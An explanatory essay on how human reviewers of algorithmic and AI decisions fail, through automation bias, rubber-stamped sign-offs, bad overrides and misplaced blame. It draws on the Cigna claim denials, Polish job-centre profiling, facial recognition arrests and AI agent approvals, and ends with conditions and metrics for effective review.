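Automation bias leads reviewers to accept wrong outputs, but they can also fail by rejecting sound ones.

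Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computerised aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. The students with the aid did worse at monitoring the flight. They missed events that the aid failed to mention (omission errors), and they followed its wrong instructions even when reliable instruments contradicted them (commission errors). A loan officer makes an omission error if she overlooks a forged payslip because the model didn't flag it. She makes a commission error if she follows the model's advice to refuse an applicant over a debt that the file shows belongs to someone else.

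Automation bias is especially likely when a system is reliable. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a machine is nearly always right, and that they can become careless after a long period without problems. An officer who has found nothing wrong in 500 files has a good reason to read the next one quickly, even though it may contain a mistake.

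The opposite failure is overriding sound advice. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI significantly less than others did, and as a result they and the AI performed worse together.

The researchers also gave some participants a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. It made people's opinions of their own ability more accurate but didn't significantly improve how well they used the AI's advice. People who had underestimated themselves used the advice less well after the tutorial, perhaps because learning that they were better than they thought made them feel superior to the AI.

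Both failures occur in real decisions. Green reports that police in London thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number of people in jail. Some of those judges may have had good reasons that the algorithm didn't consider. But judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, which is harder to defend.

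An organisation can't fix this just by telling reviewers to override the model more often or less often. If reviewers can't tell the model's good decisions from its bad ones, those who override more often will overrule more of both.

### Doctors who denied claims in seconds

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying in a letter signed by one of its doctors that the test was not "medically necessary".

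The investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records of how Cigna handled such claims. A computer checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of acceptable illnesses for the test. If it wasn't, the claim went to a doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed off on denials in batches without opening patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to sign off on 50.

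According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 of them.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care, so the denials affected only who paid.

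The computer in this case used a fixed list rather than learning from data, but a doctor who never opens the file would add just as little to the decisions of a more advanced AI. The records don't show how many denials were wrong. An executive who helped design the system said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. A careful doctor might have denied many of the same claims, but a doctor who spends about a second on each one can't find those where the list is wrong.

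The right of appeal helped van Terheyden, but slowly. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, which he could hardly have had without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer looked at his medical record and found it justified the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

### Job centres that rarely changed a profile

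In 2014 Poland introduced a scoring system for unemployed people. It assigned each person to one of three groups based on 24 facts about them, such as age, disability and answers given in an interview. The group determined what help a person could apply for. The third group, about 30% of the total, was offered little in practice.

The government intended the score as advice, and staff could reject it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they rejected it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most staff lacked the time to consider the decision in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned it.

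Such a low rate would have been fine if nearly all the profiles had been right, but the staff didn't trust the system that much. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

The low rate may also hide some human influence. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics and found that staff sometimes worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. For example, a clerk had to match each person's open answer about what stopped them from working to one of 22 options, and could presumably affect the profile by choosing a different option. This might have helped the person, but the override statistics would not have shown that anything was wrong with the algorithm.

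The system ended because of action by outsiders, not job centre staff. Campaigners went to court to obtain details of the scoring, the state auditors found that it could lead to discrimination, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government had set out the data the system used in the wrong kind of law. The government then decided to scrap the system by December 2019.

### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

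Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise that humans keep their discretion, and seven say that human involvement must be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Governments can satisfy the first by adding a token human to the process. People with discretion often use it badly. The third requires people who can override the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information, but these conditions either don't improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

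If oversight doesn't work, requiring it can do harm. People who would otherwise object to a faulty algorithm may accept it because they think a human will catch its mistakes. An agency can then adopt the algorithm without fixing it.

Green's main example is the appeal of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing involved a secret risk score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about such scores but allowed judges to use them as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it needs to be accurate, which the judge's discretion doesn't ensure.

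Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they start. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system instead of the people who operate it.

The evidence on human reviewers is somewhat less bleak than this argument suggests. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators spotted a machine's errors. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. The bird experiment shows that people can improve on an AI when they are better at the task.

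Green's remedy for bad overrides is also too simple. Like Huq, Green wants agencies to add any important fact that an algorithm ignores, but would have them stop using the algorithm if they can't. No model can allow for every case like the plumber's kidney donation, so an agency that followed this advice strictly could hardly use an algorithm for anything.

The evidence that oversight rules protect bad systems consists of examples in which officials use human oversight as a defence. These examples don't show how often an agency would have dropped a system without that defence. To find out, researchers could compare similar agencies in places with and without such rules. Until then, it seems fair to treat the protection of bad systems as a serious risk, especially since Green's proposal to test oversight before relying on it would be sensible even if the risk were small.

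Green defines human oversight narrowly, as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision, so the criticism doesn't apply to audits or to the power to withdraw a whole system. The Polish courts and auditors did much better than the clerks.

### Who takes the blame?

A reviewer who can't prevent mistakes may still take the blame for them. Madeleine Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

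Green describes a case from Detroit in which police arrested the wrong man, who was Black, after a false facial recognition match. The three companies that produced the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

The investigators were partly to blame. The system was wrong 96% of the time, so they had strong reason to look for other evidence. But the chief and the companies had chosen to use the system, and blaming two officers drew attention away from that choice.

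One reply to Elish is that responsibility doesn't have to fall on the wrong person. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is morally responsible only if she has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation and controls her own actions. Several people can meet these conditions at once, so a detective and a police chief can share responsibility. The bank employee with 300 refusals to confirm fails at least the knowledge requirement.

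Overseers seem to feel this difference themselves. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash than those with one. But an angry public, or an employer looking for someone to dismiss, may see the overseer's part differently.

Holding reviewers accountable can also backfire. Reviewers who expect to explain their decisions may pay more attention. But if they have to file a report only when they override the AI, they will probably agree with it more often. The Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors had a similar effect.

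### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Approving every action of an AI agent is much like confirming 300 refusals. A programmer who clicks "allow" for the fortieth time in an hour will probably read the command less carefully than the first. This may be one reason experienced Claude Code users in Anthropic's data are less likely than new users to approve actions one by one.

Automation bias could explain that difference, but the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned to save their attention for when something looks wrong.

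Anthropic's figures don't measure whether the work got better. Like an override, an interruption helps if the agent was about to make a mistake and wastes time if the agent was right. To judge the users' interruptions, one would need to know how many prevented an error and how many errors occurred without an interruption.

### What effective review needs

Sterz and colleagues argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person can reduce it only if she meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to a loan reviewer.

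| Condition | What it means for a loan reviewer | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | The bank acts on her overrides | A button that does nothing, or too little time to press it |
| Knowledge of the case | She can see the applicant's file and knows the model's weaknesses | Seeing only a score |
| Self-control | She can keep her attention on the work and act on her own judgment | Exhaustion, or a job so dull that her mind wanders |
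| Fitting intentions | She wants to find mistakes | A bonus for speed, or prejudice against some applicants |

The first three conditions make the reviewer morally responsible for the review, and the fourth makes her likely to do it well. How fully she must meet each condition depends on the job. Stopping a factory robot takes a working button and quick reactions, while reviewing a loan takes much more knowledge.

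In the two cases of nominal review, the main problem was a lack of time, information or incentive to examine cases, rather than a lack of the power to override, which the law often focuses on. The Polish clerks could reject a profile but had neither the time to examine it nor much encouragement to do so. Cigna's doctors reportedly saw no patient records, and the company sent them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases.

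A reviewer's intentions depend partly on her job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that people are more likely to want to do oversight well if the work is motivating and satisfying. Keeping oversight separate from conflicting duties also helps. A manager who must both hire the best candidates and check the AI for unfairness may neglect the checking if it gets in the way of hiring.

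A reviewer's knowledge of a case can depend on the order in which she sees the information. Seeing the model's score first makes her notice evidence that agrees with it. A bank, for example, could ask her to reach her own view before it shows her the score. This seems to reduce the effect, but people like such systems less. It also takes longer, since she has to decide each case herself.

Careful review costs money, and a rule that ignores this will produce more sign-offs. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, they would have needed 25,000 hours instead of 100, or nearly 80 full-time doctors for those two months. The executive who helped design the system said manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. An organisation that can't afford this has to review fewer cases, and it can choose them by how uncertain the AI's output is or how much harm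 a mistake would do.

An evaluation of human review also has to measure whether the overrides are right, which the override rate doesn't show. If a bank tests a reviewer with planted files, it should include correct decisions as well as wrong ones, or someone who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

The bank can also check a random sample of real overrides. If 120 out of 200 are right, the true share is probably between 53% and 67%, so the reviewer is very likely doing more good than harm. With a sample of 50 and the same success rate, the range would be 46% to 74%, so the reviewer could still be doing more harm than good. At the override rate of the Polish job centres, the bank would need more than 20,000 decisions to collect 200 overrides.

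Finding out whether an override was right can be difficult. A bank will learn whether a borrower repays if its reviewer approves someone the model refused, but not if she refuses someone the model approved. The bank could lend to a small random sample of the people she refused and see whether they repay, though it would lose money on some of those loans. A court couldn't so easily release defendants at random, so it might have to ask experienced judges to assess a sample of cases without seeing the algorithm's answer or the first judge's.

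If most of the overrides are wrong, the bank can give the reviewer more time, fuller files or different cases, and then measure again before deciding whether to abolish the review.
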